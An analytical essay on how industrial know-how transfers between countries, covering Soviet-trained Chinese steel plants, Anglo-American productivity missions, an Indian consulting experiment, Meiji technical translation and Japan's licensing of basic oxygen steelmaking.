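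More than 130 trainees went to Kharkov for a year in two groups between 1956 and 1958. The two sides agreed an individual programme and supervisor for each trainee in advance, using notes on the trainee's skills and knowledge of Russian. The first group spent about ten months learning Russian before leaving, many of them in Changchun, where they also practised on an assembly line at the new car works. If all the trainees followed that timetable, they spent about 240 person-years in training before the plant made its first tractor.

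Luoyang prepared much better than Stalingrad, which had sent fewer than half of its planned trainees abroad and opened before they came back. Luoyang's first group left in August 1956, so its members could be home well before the plant built its first tractor in 1958. But Luoyang took five years to get from agreement to first tractor, while Stalingrad opened about eighteen months after its planners turned to American designers, though it could barely make tractors at first. Luoyang's careful training should have shortened the time from first tractor to full production, but the date of the first tractor is no evidence that it did.

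Some of Luoyang's difficulties came from its surroundings. Harbin, in the north-east, offered the best conditions for the plant, but it was close to the border and the planners feared another war, so they chose Luoyang, which had no industrial base. Electricity was so scarce there that new workers usually began on the night shift, whereas Kharkov had worked mainly by day. The tractor was too heavy and clumsy for rice fields, so even a perfect copy was useful only in the wheat provinces.

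### Why machines and teachers came late

Most of the equipment for China had to be made to order, and Soviet factories often lacked the capacity. Under pressure to produce more than they could, they had accidents. Fires, floods and railway crashes destroyed critical machinery that was ready or nearly ready to ship.

The Soviet experts were late for other reasons. There were few of them, and they had to learn the newest machines before they could leave for China. They also depended on translators, who often took longer than planned to learn Chinese. Each translator had learned the vocabulary of one project and each expert one set of machines, so the Chinese could not easily send a team to whichever plant was ready for it.

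Some Soviet officials may not have minded the delays. According to *Industrial Policy and the Sino-Soviet Alliance from Transnational Perspectives*, a Business History Conference panel summary, planners in the Soviet bloc were eager to export their best-known products but anxious to stop China from catching up. The summary adds that central and local officials in China gave the specialists on site confusing orders.

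China needed steel immediately, so the two governments filled the new steel plants with old Chinese equipment, which they planned to replace as Soviet machines arrived. In 1958, a finished steelworks could therefore be operating with a Soviet layout but no Soviet equipment.

### July 1960

The alliance broke down over politics and ideology in the late 1950s. In July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped delivering machinery, with almost no warning. The experts took the relevant technical materials with them, and some blueprints were lost for good. Chinese students returned from the Soviet Union. The two governments had agreed on a later batch of projects. China completed 63 of them and abandoned 35.

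China could not get help elsewhere, because a Western embargo lasted until at least 1978. It still finished nearly all of the original projects, and according to Heblich and colleagues, only two were completed after 1962. But the completed plants differed greatly. In a shorter account of their research, Giorcelli and Li explain that China finished the steel plants that lacked Soviet machines by following the original Soviet plans and using traditional domestic equipment.

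Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan show how differently such plants could turn out. Each was to have a copy of the blast furnace plant at Red October, the works in Stalingrad (now Volgograd) whose steel had caused the tractor plant so much trouble in 1930. When the furnaces fell behind schedule, Chinese engineers started all three plants on old electric furnaces from the coastal area of Qingdao. The new furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957. Soon afterwards a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan, and the Soviet Union had not replaced it by 1960. A team of experts reached Baotou in 1958, late because its translators were still learning Chinese. The team trained the workers there but had to go home before it could go to Tangshan.

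Gardner Clark, who studied Soviet and Chinese steelmaking for decades, visited Chinese steel plants in the early 1960s, and Giorcelli and Li quote his descriptions. At Baotou he saw systematic quality control and good steel. Tangshan had equally modern equipment, but its workers "were copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and produced an enormous amount of scrap. Taiyuan looked new from a distance, but inside it resembled a Japanese or Soviet factory of the 1930s.

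Clark's account covers only three plants, too few to rule out other explanations, such as worse managers or worse ore at Tangshan. Giorcelli and Li compared all 304 steel plants to find out whether the pattern was general.

### The comparison of 304 plants

The data come from annual reports that China's Steel Association compiled on each plant from 1949 to 2000. By the time the Soviets withdrew, 98 of the plants had received machines and training, 91 only machines, and 115 neither.

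Simply comparing the three groups' output would be misleading if, for example, the plants with training had always been larger. Giorcelli and Li therefore compare changes in output. In simplified form, they estimate

log output = plant effect + year effect + *m* × (Soviet machines) + *t* × (Soviet training as well).

The plant effect removes lasting differences between plants, such as a better site, and the year effect removes anything that affected all plants in a given year. With these removed, *m* measures the gain from Soviet machines relative to plants with neither machines nor training from the Soviets, and *t* measures the further gain from adding training. Both are estimated separately for each year before and after the transfer.

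These numbers measure the effect of Soviet help only if the three groups' output would have moved in parallel without it. That assumption would be doubtful if planners had sent the teachers to the most promising plants. But fires, crashes and slow translators may have determined, almost by luck, which plants were still waiting in July 1960, and that would make the assumption much more believable.

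| What had arrived by July 1960 | Plants | Example | Later output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines and training | 98 | Baotou | 8% above machine-only plants after 2 years, 19% after 20, 49% after 40 |
| Machines only | 91 | Tangshan | 12% above plants with neither after 7 years, no clear gain after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | Taiyuan | Mostly flat |

For the first two years, plants that received new Soviet machines but no training produced no more than plants still using old Chinese equipment, even though the Soviet machines were among the best steelmaking equipment in the world. The newly equipped plants' advantage then grew to a peak of only 12 per cent in about the seventh year, and faded as the machines aged.

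Within two years, plants that received training produced more steel than those that received only machines, and the gap kept widening. The gap in productivity (output after allowing for workers, capital and materials) grew in much the same way and reached 46 per cent after 40 years. Both groups used similar amounts of labour, coke and iron, so the trained plants were making more steel from the same inputs.

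The 49 per cent lead averages only about 1 per cent per year. The first two years matter most for start-up time. In those years, training raised output by about 8 per cent, while machines without training had no detectable effect. However, annual figures can't show how many months a plant took to reach design capacity.

The third group is also an imperfect test of what drawings can do alone. Their buildings followed Soviet plans and their output hardly grew, but it is unclear how much of the documentation they had, because Giorcelli and Li count blueprints as part of the package that came with the machines. No plant received training without machines, so the study can't show whether Soviet teachers would have achieved much with the old furnaces.

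### What the trained plants did differently

The gains came partly from better routines. Soviet experts taught Chinese staff to sample molten iron systematically, which cut the time needed to find its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two. Workers could then correct a batch while it was still liquid instead of finding the fault in the finished product. Twenty years after the transfer, plants whose staff had been trained scrapped about 16 per cent less output than plants that had received only machines. Their customers, who had no reason to overstate the steel's quality, also rejected less of it.

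Giorcelli and Li also report that trained plants made up to 23 per cent more crude steel, which they treat as the best grade. But crude steel usually means steel before rolling and finishing, so the figures on scrap and rejected deliveries are better evidence of quality.

Maintenance may have mattered even more. Trained plants did more planned maintenance, and after 20 years they lost 22 percentage points less of their available time to unexpected stoppages. Even if the trained plants ran all the time available, the machine-only plants ran at most 78 per cent of it. The trained plants therefore had at least 28 per cent more running time (100 divided by 78), more than enough to account for their 19 per cent higher output. If these figures are right, the most valuable lesson may have been how to prevent breakdowns, which Stalingrad's workers had learned by badly damaging their machines.

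The gap kept growing after the Soviet machines were obsolete. Better upkeep does not explain this, because by then the trained plants were replacing those machines. In the 1960s and 1970s, with hardly any foreign contact, they developed or adopted two newer methods: the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs or billets. After 20 years, they were 65 percentage points more likely than machine-only plants to use the oxygen process and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. The machine-only plants were no more likely to use either method than plants that had received nothing.

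The experts had encouraged the plants to set up their own research laboratories. The trained plants also opened schools for technicians, which became important when the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976) suspended most advanced education. State plants could buy new equipment with the small share of profits they kept. According to Anshan's records, introducing the basic oxygen process cost 26 million yuan and introducing a continuous caster cost 44 million. The average plant kept between 8 and 18 million yuan a year, so it would have needed four to nine years of these profits to pay for both.

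When China opened to foreign trade after 1978, the trained plants exported about 34 per cent more steel to Western countries than machine-only plants did. The trained plants also bought less foreign machinery to replace their existing equipment, and more to supplement it, than machine-only plants did.

Their know-how also reached other firms. Giorcelli and Li followed 684 related plants that the Soviet Union had helped to build but never planned to equip or train. Plants linked by supplies or sales to steel plants that had received Soviet machines but no training produced about 10 per cent more than those linked to steel plants that had received neither, but were no more productive. Links to a trained plant added another 20 per cent to output and 19 per cent to productivity, probably because trained plants let staff from related plants join their courses.

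Giorcelli had earlier found a similar contrast between training and machines among Italian firms after the Second World War, which makes the Chinese pattern less likely to be peculiar to central planning.

### How well the evidence holds up

Managers in a planned economy have reason to exaggerate their output, because their rewards depend on meeting targets. Giorcelli and Li reply that the Steel Association's reports were for internal use, that people from other plants checked them, and that customers would have noticed missing steel. Exaggeration also matters less here than it would in a study of China's total output, because the comparison between groups would not change if every manager added 10 per cent. The comparison would mislead only if trained managers exaggerated more than the others. That is hard to reconcile with their higher exports, since Western buyers would not have paid for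 steel they did not receive.

The published figures raise other doubts. One table gives average output before the transfer as about 600 million tons per plant, which is impossible for a works with about 3,500 employees and must be an error in the units. The standard deviation of output is also suspiciously small, at 3 or 4 per cent of the average, although workforces varied by 20 to 30 per cent and the plants were copies of 14 different Soviet ones. Giorcelli and Li suggest that the shared use of old Chinese equipment evened out the differences. Alternatively, some of the early figures may reflect quotas more than production. Giorcelli and Li also put steel's share of the programme's spending at 45 per cent, but their average per project implies about 19 per cent.

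The trained plants had expected their experts to arrive in late 1958, on average, and stay about three years, so a typical plant should have been only about halfway through its training when the experts left. Yet Giorcelli and Li count only nine plants as having unfinished training, each with at least 32 of its 36 months completed. Either many experts came early, which contradicts the history of delays, or many stays were much shorter than planned. If the stays were shorter, Giorcelli and Li may be counting some plants as fully trained that received only part of the training.

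This also affects the check on whether late plants were different from the start. Plants in all three groups were about the same size, were due to receive similar equipment at similar times, and were equally close to coal. Giorcelli and Li report that output in the three groups followed the same trend for five years before the transfer. But the average steel project started in 1955 and was due to receive its machines in 1957, which leaves little time for five years of earlier production. The evidence that the groups were alike is therefore weaker than it looks, though nothing in it suggests that the Soviet Union favoured the better plants.

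There were also fewer independent chance events than plants, because one fire could delay several plants and the 304 plants belonged to only 20 clusters. Giorcelli and Li allow for this when they calculate their margins of error, but 20 clusters is a small number for that calculation. They find no sign that the government later gave the trained plants more materials or loans. Leaving out Manchuria hardly changes the results, so the Japanese engineers do not explain them.

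The Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise at extreme speed that began in 1958, is a more serious complication because it coincided with the transfers. It prioritised steel output over almost everything else, encouraged people to make iron in backyard furnaces, and was the main cause of a famine that killed at least 16 million people. Giorcelli and Li find that the famine was about equally severe in the counties that hosted the three groups. They also argue that the campaign favoured simple domestic methods, so it should have hidden the benefits of Soviet help.

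Clark thought that Soviet methods for saving materials helped managers cope with the pressure to meet production targets. If so, untrained plants may have damaged their new machines in the rush while trained plants protected theirs. Some of the measured benefit of training would then have come from limiting the harm of a disastrous policy, and a country with more realistic targets would gain less from training.

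The best check is a separate source, a 1985 government survey of large firms in all industries. In that survey, projects that had received both machines and training had about 42 per cent more value added than projects that had received only machines, which did no better than projects that had received neither. Because the two sets of records agree, training probably made a large and lasting difference. The exact percentages are much less reliable, especially for the early years, which matter most for start-up.

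### What the plants did to the places around them

Giorcelli and Li estimate that the benefits of the 156 Projects up to 1978 were about two and a half times their cost. That is too generous, because they count everything the projects added to GDP as a benefit. Without the projects, the workers and materials would have produced something elsewhere, but Giorcelli and Li subtract only an estimate of lost farm output.

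Heblich and colleagues compare the host counties with similar counties that received no project. In 1982, output per head was about 80 per cent higher in the host counties. By 2010 it was nearly 20 per cent lower, and a smaller share of people worked in industry.

Planners did not choose the sites at random, so Heblich and colleagues use the planners' fear of American bombers to compare counties. In the early 1950s, planners preferred places that Soviet and North Korean air bases could protect. After 1960 the Soviet bases became a threat, and the advantage disappeared. Two counties equally suitable for industry could therefore have had different chances of getting a plant, for a reason that soon stopped mattering.

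The protected counties were mostly far from the southern coast, which boomed after China opened to trade, and that alone could explain their decline by 2010. The decline remains when Heblich and colleagues account for distance from ports or exclude the south, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Their estimate also covers three decades in which planners kept directing resources to the host counties, so it does not isolate the effect of Soviet machines and teachers.

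The Soviet-aided plants mostly stayed productive and kept patenting, but other firms in the host counties were about a quarter less productive than similar firms elsewhere and applied for far fewer patents. Heblich and colleagues blame overspecialisation. A firm that supplied a big plant, or processed its products, could prosper from that business without inventing anything. Other industries had few clusters to grow in, and ambitious graduates tended to leave. Among college-educated managers from the host counties, the share who had moved away was about 9 percentage points higher.

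This and Giorcelli and Li's finding that firms linked to trained plants did well can both be true, because the studies use different comparison groups. Giorcelli and Li compare those firms with firms linked to other Soviet-aided plants, while Heblich and colleagues compare them with firms in counties that had no such plant. A supplier to the trained works at Baotou could have outperformed a supplier to the works at Tangshan and still have fallen behind a similar firm in a county without a Soviet-aided plant.

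## Learning by visiting and by reading: productivity missions, study tours and translated manuals

Soviet engineers planned to stay in each Chinese plant for about three years. A visit of a few weeks costs far less, and a translated manual can serve any number of plants, so countries that wanted foreign methods have tried both on a large scale. Organised visits took the form of productivity missions, in which a group from one country's industry toured another country's plants, wrote a report and tried to persuade people at home to change.

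### How a mission worked

In 1948, Stafford Cripps, the British Chancellor, and Paul Hoffman, who ran the Marshall Plan of American aid to western Europe, founded the best-known scheme, the Anglo-American Council on Productivity. Its members were employers and trade unionists from both countries. American factories then made at least twice as much per worker as British ones. By the time the council closed in 1952, 66 teams with more than 900 members in total had visited the United States.

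Most teams represented one industry, such as steel founding, while others studied a subject that mattered to many, such as materials handling. Employers and unions picked a mix of managers, technicians and shop-floor workers, who toured American plants for about six weeks and then wrote a joint report. The council published the report, and team members discussed it at their industry's meetings. But the council had no authority over firms, so any change depended on managers who mostly hadn't been on the trip.

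The mixed teams were sensible. A moulder and an accountant notice different things, so a team with both is less likely to miss something because nobody knew to ask about it. A union member could also tell sceptical colleagues whether the Americans had better methods or simply worked harder.

Many teams reported that American machines were not much better than British ones. They put more weight on mechanical handling, long runs of a few standard products, and careful costing and planning. Visitors can see or ask about these things, but skill is harder to observe. To learn how a crew repairs a furnace, a visitor has to be there when it breaks down, whereas counting the men around it takes only a minute.

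The missions also gave their members very little time in the plants. Nine hundred people visiting for six weeks is about 104 person-years, spread across most of British industry. The Chinese tractor plant at Luoyang devoted more than twice as many person-years to preparing its own trainees, and even the few trainees Stalingrad sent to America had months to study a trade.

Other Marshall Plan countries ran their own missions, and the European Productivity Agency coordinated much of this work from 1953. Japan founded its Productivity Center in 1955, with American and Japanese money, and sent several hundred teams abroad over the next few years. The Center also brought American specialists to Japan to lecture, so managers who had stayed at home could question them directly.

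### Reports that changed little

Lancashire's cotton industry had a mission before the council existed. In 1944 a team under Frank Platt visited American mills, found that they needed far fewer workers than British mills for the same output, and urged British firms to re-equip. In 1948 Parliament offered a subsidy for new spinning machinery, but take-up was low. Mill owners knew what the Americans did but did not think it would be profitable to do the same. They could sell everything they made on old machines they had already paid for, and many remembered the slump of the 1920s and expected Indian and Japanese competition to return.

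British critics of the later missions similarly argued that Britain's home market was too small for American production runs, and that export customers wanted variety. Steel was scarce, and so were the dollars to buy American machines. Wages were also much lower than in America, so there was less to gain from saving labour. For example, a 6,000-dollar conveyor that replaced one worker would pay for itself in two years if the worker earned 3,000 dollars a year, but in six years if he earned 1,000. A British manager could therefore believe everything in the report and still have good reason not to buy the conveyor.

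The economic historian Stephen Broadberry makes a broader version of this argument in *The Productivity Race* (1997). He argues that British industry's skilled workers and varied customers suited flexible production, and that firms that copied American mass production often gave up that strength without gaining the American one. In *Exporting the "Gospel of Productivity"* (1997), Nick Tiratsoo and Jim Tomlinson put more of the blame on employers who were indifferent or hostile to American advice.

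Both are probably right about different recommendations. A firm paying low wages has good reason not to buy a conveyor, but it should still know what each product costs to make. Japan's experience also weakens the British excuses. In the 1950s its wages were lower than Britain's and its markets for many manufactured goods were smaller, yet its firms adopted a great deal from abroad. But Japanese firms had one large advantage because they were building many new plants and could use an American layout from the start, while British firms often had to tear out part of an existing plant first.

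That difference is also why Japan's growth is weak evidence of the missions' effect. Britain and Japan both sent hundreds of people to America and got very different results. Measuring what a visit adds requires comparing firms that went with similar firms that did not.

### The retracted study of Italian firms

On 1 December 2026, the *American Economic Review* retracted the study that economists had for several years thought provided that comparison, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli 2019). The study examined the Productivity Program of 1952 to 1958, through which the United States took Italian managers to American firms and helped Italian companies obtain advanced American machines. Its results should not be used as evidence, but they still need explaining because hundreds of other works cite the study.

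According to the article, many firms had applied to the programme before an unexpected budget cut limited it to five provinces, which Ansell (2026), in *Performing the Social Sciences*, lists as Vicenza, Pisa, Monza, Salerno and Palermo. Firms in those provinces could take part and similar applicants elsewhere could not, for a reason unrelated to how good they were. If that had been true, comparing the two groups' later records would have come close to a randomised experiment.

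Giorcelli reported that firms whose managers went to America were more likely to survive, and had higher sales and productivity, than excluded applicants for at least fifteen years. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains flattened out. Firms that had both the trips and the machines reportedly gained more than the sum of the two separate effects.

The economic historian Davide Cantoni (2026) checked the archives for a comment on *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*. He found no sign that the programme was limited to particular provinces (Monza did not become a province until 2004), and he could not locate the records on participating firms. Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026) reports that he counted 360 participants, compared with 1,275 in the original paper.

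These faults are far worse than an inflated headcount, and better statistics would not fix them. If the programme had no regional limit, the excluded firms were not a natural comparison group. If the balance sheets cannot be found, nobody can check that there were any results to compare.

Giorcelli answered the journal's questions with images of documents that she dated to the 1950s. Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026) reports that a font specialist hired by the journal found text from the digital era in nine of the ten images and thought someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. The editor also traced the original sources of two images, and neither matched what Giorcelli had supplied. She contests the retraction.

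Italians did travel to American firms under the programme. The retraction leaves the effect of those trips unknown, but it is not evidence that the visitors learned nothing.

The retraction also weakens the case for training in China. The Italian result showed the same pattern as Giorcelli and Li's comparison of Chinese steel plants and had seemed to support it, but it no longer can. Only the Italian article has been retracted, but Il Post reports that other economists have since gone through Giorcelli's work and say that many things in it do not add up, and that she had not yet replied to them. The Chinese figures already contained oddities. A forecaster should not rely on their percentages, including those from the 1985 survey, which the same two economists analysed, until somebody else has checked the plant records.

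### Teaching management inside Indian weaving plants

A randomised experiment in India gives much firmer evidence on how teaching on site compares with giving advice. Between 2008 and 2010, Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues worked with an international consulting company in 28 plants owned by 17 cotton-weaving firms. The firms averaged 270 employees, which was fairly large for the industry.

Consultants first spent about a month at the plants in both groups, diagnosing problems and recommending changes. They then stayed for four more months at the treatment plants, which were chosen at random, and helped the managers make the changes. The control plants therefore got roughly what a good mission provides, an informed account of what to do differently, but theirs was better because it concerned their own looms.

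The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices that were standard in well-run factories elsewhere, such as recording each quality defect, servicing machines before they fail, and tracking how much yarn is in stock. None of these practices is secret or hard to describe, so if written advice is ever enough, it should have been enough here.

The diagnosis alone helped only a little. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), the first paper on the experiment, Bloom and his co-authors report that treatment plants increased their use of the 38 practices by about 38 percentage points, or some 14 practices. The control plants, which received only the diagnosis, increased theirs by about 12 points, and some of that might have happened anyway. Productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, relative to the control plants.

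The paper suggests that the main obstacle was information. Some owners had never heard of a practice, and others did not believe it would pay in their plant. Four months of help could persuade the second group where a report could not, because the managers saw their own defect records improve. This is plausible, but the consultants' daily presence may also have put pressure on the managers.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned nine years after the experiment and found that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The treatment plants still used many more of the practices than the control plants and still performed significantly better.

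The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policy, gives the long-run gain as 26.7 per cent more looms per employee, mainly because the firms employed about a quarter fewer people. This figure measures labour saved, not how much cloth each loom made. Firms that had received the full programme were also more likely to be paying for consultants years later, and had improved in areas the programme had not covered, such as marketing. The Lab suggests that small improvements prompted by a diagnosis may be less stable than large ones made with intensive help.

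Managers commonly said that a practice had lapsed because the person who ran it had left or because the firm's director no longer had time for it. Both problems also arose at Stalingrad, where the foremen kept having to train replacements. This suggests that a practice is fairly likely to last only once it has survived its first change of manager.

Many of the practices also spread to the owners' other plants, which had received no help, but few spread to the other firms in the study. An owner can move a manager between plants or require staff to use a form. A competitor would have to hear about the practice, believe in it and find someone to introduce it, and most readers of a mission's report are in the same position.

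Seventeen firms are a small sample, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The plants were also already running, with trained weavers and familiar machines. Teaching managers to run an existing mill better is easier than starting a new one, and a 17 per cent gain is small compared with the gap between a plant's first month and its design capacity. The comparison between advice and help should apply to new plants better than the percentages do. A new plant needs to change more at once, so advice alone is unlikely to work better there.

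### Translated manuals in Meiji Japan

The strongest case for learning by reading comes from Japan after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which brought in a government determined to industrialise. Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024) describes how Japan went from exporting unprocessed goods to specialising in manufactured exports in under fifteen years. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that technical books in Japanese made much of this possible.

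In the mid-nineteenth century, people who could not read English, French or German had very few technical books to learn from. Translating these books into Japanese was difficult because the language had no words for many of the machines. If each translator invented a different word for the same valve, a mechanic using two manuals would be confused. The Japanese state therefore paid for dictionaries and standard terms as well as translations. This work had begun before the Meiji Restoration, at a government institute for the study of "barbarian books".

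The researchers used library catalogues to count technical books in each language, and British patents to estimate how much each industry could gain from Industrial Revolution technology. Few countries kept good records of factory productivity in this period, so the researchers inferred it from exports. If a country's exports in one industry grow faster than its other exports, and faster than other countries' exports of the same goods, the industry has probably become relatively more productive.

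Comparative advantage shifted towards the industries that had most to gain from technical knowledge, but only in countries and colonies with access to that knowledge in their own language. Juhász and colleagues find that this pattern appeared in Japan only after the government had codified a vast amount of technical knowledge. In an earlier version of the paper, they placed the turning point at about the time when as much technical knowledge was available in Japanese as had been available in German in 1870.

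Comparing industries rules out explanations that would affect them all equally. If a new banking law raised growth by three percentage points in every industry, the gap in growth between industries with much to learn from the West and those with little would stay the same. A rival explanation needs a cause that favoured the same industries and started at about the same time.

Several things other than translation could explain the growth of these industries. The Meiji government employed hundreds of foreign engineers and teachers, who would have been most useful in these same industries, as would imported machines. Students came home from foreign universities, and the new engineering colleges produced graduates who could both read the books and run a workshop. Growth may also have led to the books, since a growing spinning industry gives publishers a reason to print books on spinning. The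 timing is weaker evidence than it might be, because a government that pays for translation in a given decade is probably doing all these other things too.

The cross-country pattern is harder to attribute to other causes. Many poor regions imported machines and foreign engineers in the nineteenth century, mostly for railways and mines, without a similar shift in their exports. This fits the claim by Juhász and colleagues that codified knowledge in the local language was necessary for absorbing these technologies. They don't claim it was sufficient, and the pattern doesn't show that it was. A mill with machines and a foreign foreman but no manual might have failed after the foreman left, because his Japanese successors would have had nothing to consult.

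The result also concerns whole industries over decades. A good library could lower the cost of every later plant but do little to shorten the first one's start-up time. Translation can remove a language barrier only once, so more of it will not speed up a plant whose engineers already read the supplier's documents.

### When looking and reading are enough

Collins's laser builders failed when they worked from incomplete articles, and better documents would have helped them somewhat. The advice to the Indian weavers left out very little, but most of them still did not follow it. They needed someone in the plant to help them start.

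A visit is worthwhile when it can settle a decision. A firm choosing between two layouts, or wondering whether anyone runs a line with half as many people, can get its answer in an afternoon, and seeing a thing work is much more convincing than reading that it does. The visitors should already run something similar, so that they can recognize what is unusual. They should also include the person who will approve the order for new equipment. Many British missions had visitors with the right experience but did not include that person.

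Factories can learn more processes from reading alone than the laser story suggests, as long as the process is old, the machines are standard and mistakes cost little. A competent machine shop can buy a common lathe and learn to use it from the handbook, because its staff already have most of the know-how and can try again with another piece of steel, but it would be foolish to start a blast furnace from a handbook alone.

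For a new plant in an unfamiliar industry, visits and documents are therefore most useful before anyone orders equipment, when changing the layout requires only a new drawing. They are a poor substitute for experienced people at start-up. Even after sending a team abroad for six weeks and translating every manual, a planner should budget for teachers on site, and should probably keep them there until the plant has shown it can run after its first manager leaves.

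## Licensing a process and improving it: Japan and basic oxygen steelmaking

Japanese steelmakers in the 1950s had much less to learn than the founders of a plant in an unfamiliar industry. They already ran blast furnaces, steel furnaces and rolling mills, and they licensed an Austrian process that replaced only the middle step. Within ten years they were using it to make most of Japan's steel, and American firms later paid to use their improvements.

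### Blowing oxygen onto iron

A blast furnace turns iron ore and coke into molten pig iron, which is brittle because it contains too much carbon (about 4.5 per cent at Yawata, Japan's largest steel company). Making steel means removing most of the carbon, along with silicon, phosphorus and other impurities. In the early 1950s most Japanese steel came from open hearths, which are wide, shallow furnaces where burning oil or gas heats pig iron and scrap (old metal) for hours.

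The basic oxygen furnace, or converter, is a deep vessel with a lance, a water-cooled pipe that blows nearly pure oxygen down onto molten iron. The oxygen burns out the carbon, which gives off enough heat to keep the metal liquid without fuel. Added lime forms a slag that absorbs the phosphorus. Older converters blew air through the iron. According to *Historical overview on the development of converter steelmaking* (Holappa, 2019), the switch to oxygen was hard and did not succeed on an industrial scale until engineers developed the top lance. Basic oxygen converters now make over 70 per cent of the world's steel.

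A basic oxygen converter takes about 45 minutes per batch, compared with six hours for an open hearth of the time (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2005, *Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity*). Hourly output rose by a smaller factor, because the first converters held less metal and the best open hearths had become faster. In *Recent Trends in Iron and Steel Making in Japan*, Wada, the director of Yawata's research laboratory, reported a record of 28 tons an hour for a 100-ton open hearth, or a batch about every three and a half hours. A 50-ton converter with a 45-minute cycle makes 67 tons an hour, about 2.4 times that record.

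The converter also uses less scrap, because cold metal absorbs heat and the only heat available comes from the impurities. At Yawata, molten iron made up about 85 per cent of the charge. Whether a converter saves money therefore depends on the price of scrap. Tarr (1980), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, collected the cost studies in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*. For new plants in Latin America, converters were 3 to 20 per cent cheaper per ton. Vaughan and Russell found that, compared with an efficient existing open hearth, a converter saved at most 1.10 dollars a ton in running costs, and cost over 7 dollars a ton more to run when scrap was cheap.

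### One licence for a whole industry

The process came from the Austrian steelworks at Linz and Donawitz, and steelmakers often call it LD after them. Primetals Technologies, a plant builder, dates the first trials at Linz to June 1949 and the first full-sized converter to November 1952. According to EBSCO's *Voest Develops the Basic Oxygen Process for Steelmaking*, the patent owners had already handed their patents to a new company, Brassert Oxygen Technik, which applied for protection around the world.

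Two Japanese firms wanted the process. Nippon Kokan already ran five Thomas converters, an older type, and was studying how to enrich their air blast with oxygen when it heard that the Austrian method was better. Yawata was running its own tests. Competing bids from the two firms would probably have driven up the price. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) instead formed a group of steelmakers and negotiated for them as a single buyer. Nippon Kokan took the licence in 1956, and the others received sub-licences through it.

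The licence terms come from *How Japan Innovates* (Lynn, 1982), which compares the adoption of the process in Japan and the United States. The Japanese firms would pay a fixed total of 1.4 million dollars. Each firm paid a royalty per ton that fell over time, so that all of them would have paid the same amount per ton by the time the licence expired in 1970. Japan made about 320 million tons of converter steel over those fourteen years. Lynn gives the cost as 0.36 cents a ton, though these figures work out at 0.44. North American firms faced royalties of 15 to 25 cents a ton or more. At 15 cents a ton, the Japanese firms would have paid 48 million dollars.

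Some of that bargain was luck, because a fixed fee gets cheaper per ton as output grows. In 1959 Wada expected converters to supply about 24 per cent of roughly 20 million tons of Japanese steel by 1962. If they had made that amount every year of the licence, the fee would have been about 2 cents a ton. That is still far below the American rate, so the joint negotiation probably saved money, although the Austrians may also have charged Japan less because it was still a fairly small producer.

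### The first converters

Yawata had run small air-blown converters from 1901 to 1927 and took up the idea again in 1951 because scrap was short. Its engineers built a 5-ton experimental converter and ran 1,330 batches in it between 1954 and 1956, blowing oxygen from above. They wanted to find out whether Japanese lining bricks would survive and whether the process suited Yawata's own iron, which they could not have learned from Austrian documents. The tests made at most 6,650 tons of steel, less than five days' output from the converters that followed, but they let the staff make mistakes at little expense.

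Crews began levelling the site in May 1956, started construction in October and had two 50-ton converters running in September 1957. Wada, Yawata's research director, reported "no serious difficulties" and credited the experience gained with the small converter. He had an interest in saying this, but the production figures support his account. The two converters had made 420,000 tons by October 1958 and were soon making 42,000 tons a month. If output rose steadily from zero to that rate and then stayed there, the increase took about six months. Moving the start or end date by a month changes the estimate to four or eight months. Yawata rolled 95 per cent of this steel into strip, much of it for pressed sheet, and car makers liked it because it contained little nitrogen and few stray metals from scrap.

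Nippon Kokan had two 42-ton converters running by 1958. They drew molten iron from the same heated stores as some of the company's Thomas converters, so its crews did not have to learn a new supply system.

Nakamura and Ohashi estimate that even at these experienced firms, a plant's productivity fell by more than 14 per cent when it adopted the converter, because its experience with open hearths no longer helped. They compare each furnace type's output with its labour, energy, capacity and cumulative past production, which they use as a measure of experience. They assume that a plant starts with no experience of a new furnace type, so some of the estimated fall follows from that assumption. If Yawata's staff learned anything from their 1,330 test batches, the true fall there was smaller.

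Learning also continued for years. *Effects of Re-invention on Industry Growth and Productivity* (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2011) found that one more year of using converters was associated with about 12.7 per cent more steel from the same inputs. A plant can therefore finish its start-up within months and still be well short of what its equipment can do.

### Improving the Austrian process

The licensed process had two serious faults. Slag foamed and slopped over the vessel's rim, which wasted iron, raised dust and forced crews to stop and clean up. The converter also gave off huge amounts of hot, dusty gas. Yawata introduced a fix for each in 1962, five years after its first converter started.

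To reduce the slopping, Yawata's engineers replaced the lance's single nozzle with several. The oxygen then came out more slowly and caused less splashing, which protected the lining and allowed larger converters. At Yawata the change raised steel yield by 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. Because that gain is valuable in a works that makes millions of tons, and a lance is easy to change, every Japanese converter plant in the study had the new type by 1965.

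The gas was mostly carbon monoxide, a fuel. Early converters burned it with air at the mouth, which produced more gas to cool and clean. Yawata's gas recovery system, called OG, collected it unburned so the works could use it elsewhere. The system needed a large installation beside the furnace, and only about half of the plants had it by 1965.

Nakamura and Ohashi credit the two inventions with about 30 per cent of the growth in converter productivity and conclude that Japanese steel output would have been 14 per cent lower without them. The gas system accounts for almost all of this estimated effect, which looks too high. They estimate that fitting the system to two of Yawata's seven converters raised productivity by 12.6 per cent, which implies a gain of about 44 per cent for a plant that fitted it to all of its converters. That is implausibly large for equipment that mainly saves fuel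 and cleans exhaust. Newer shops had more room for the system, so the estimate probably includes the effects of some of their other advantages.

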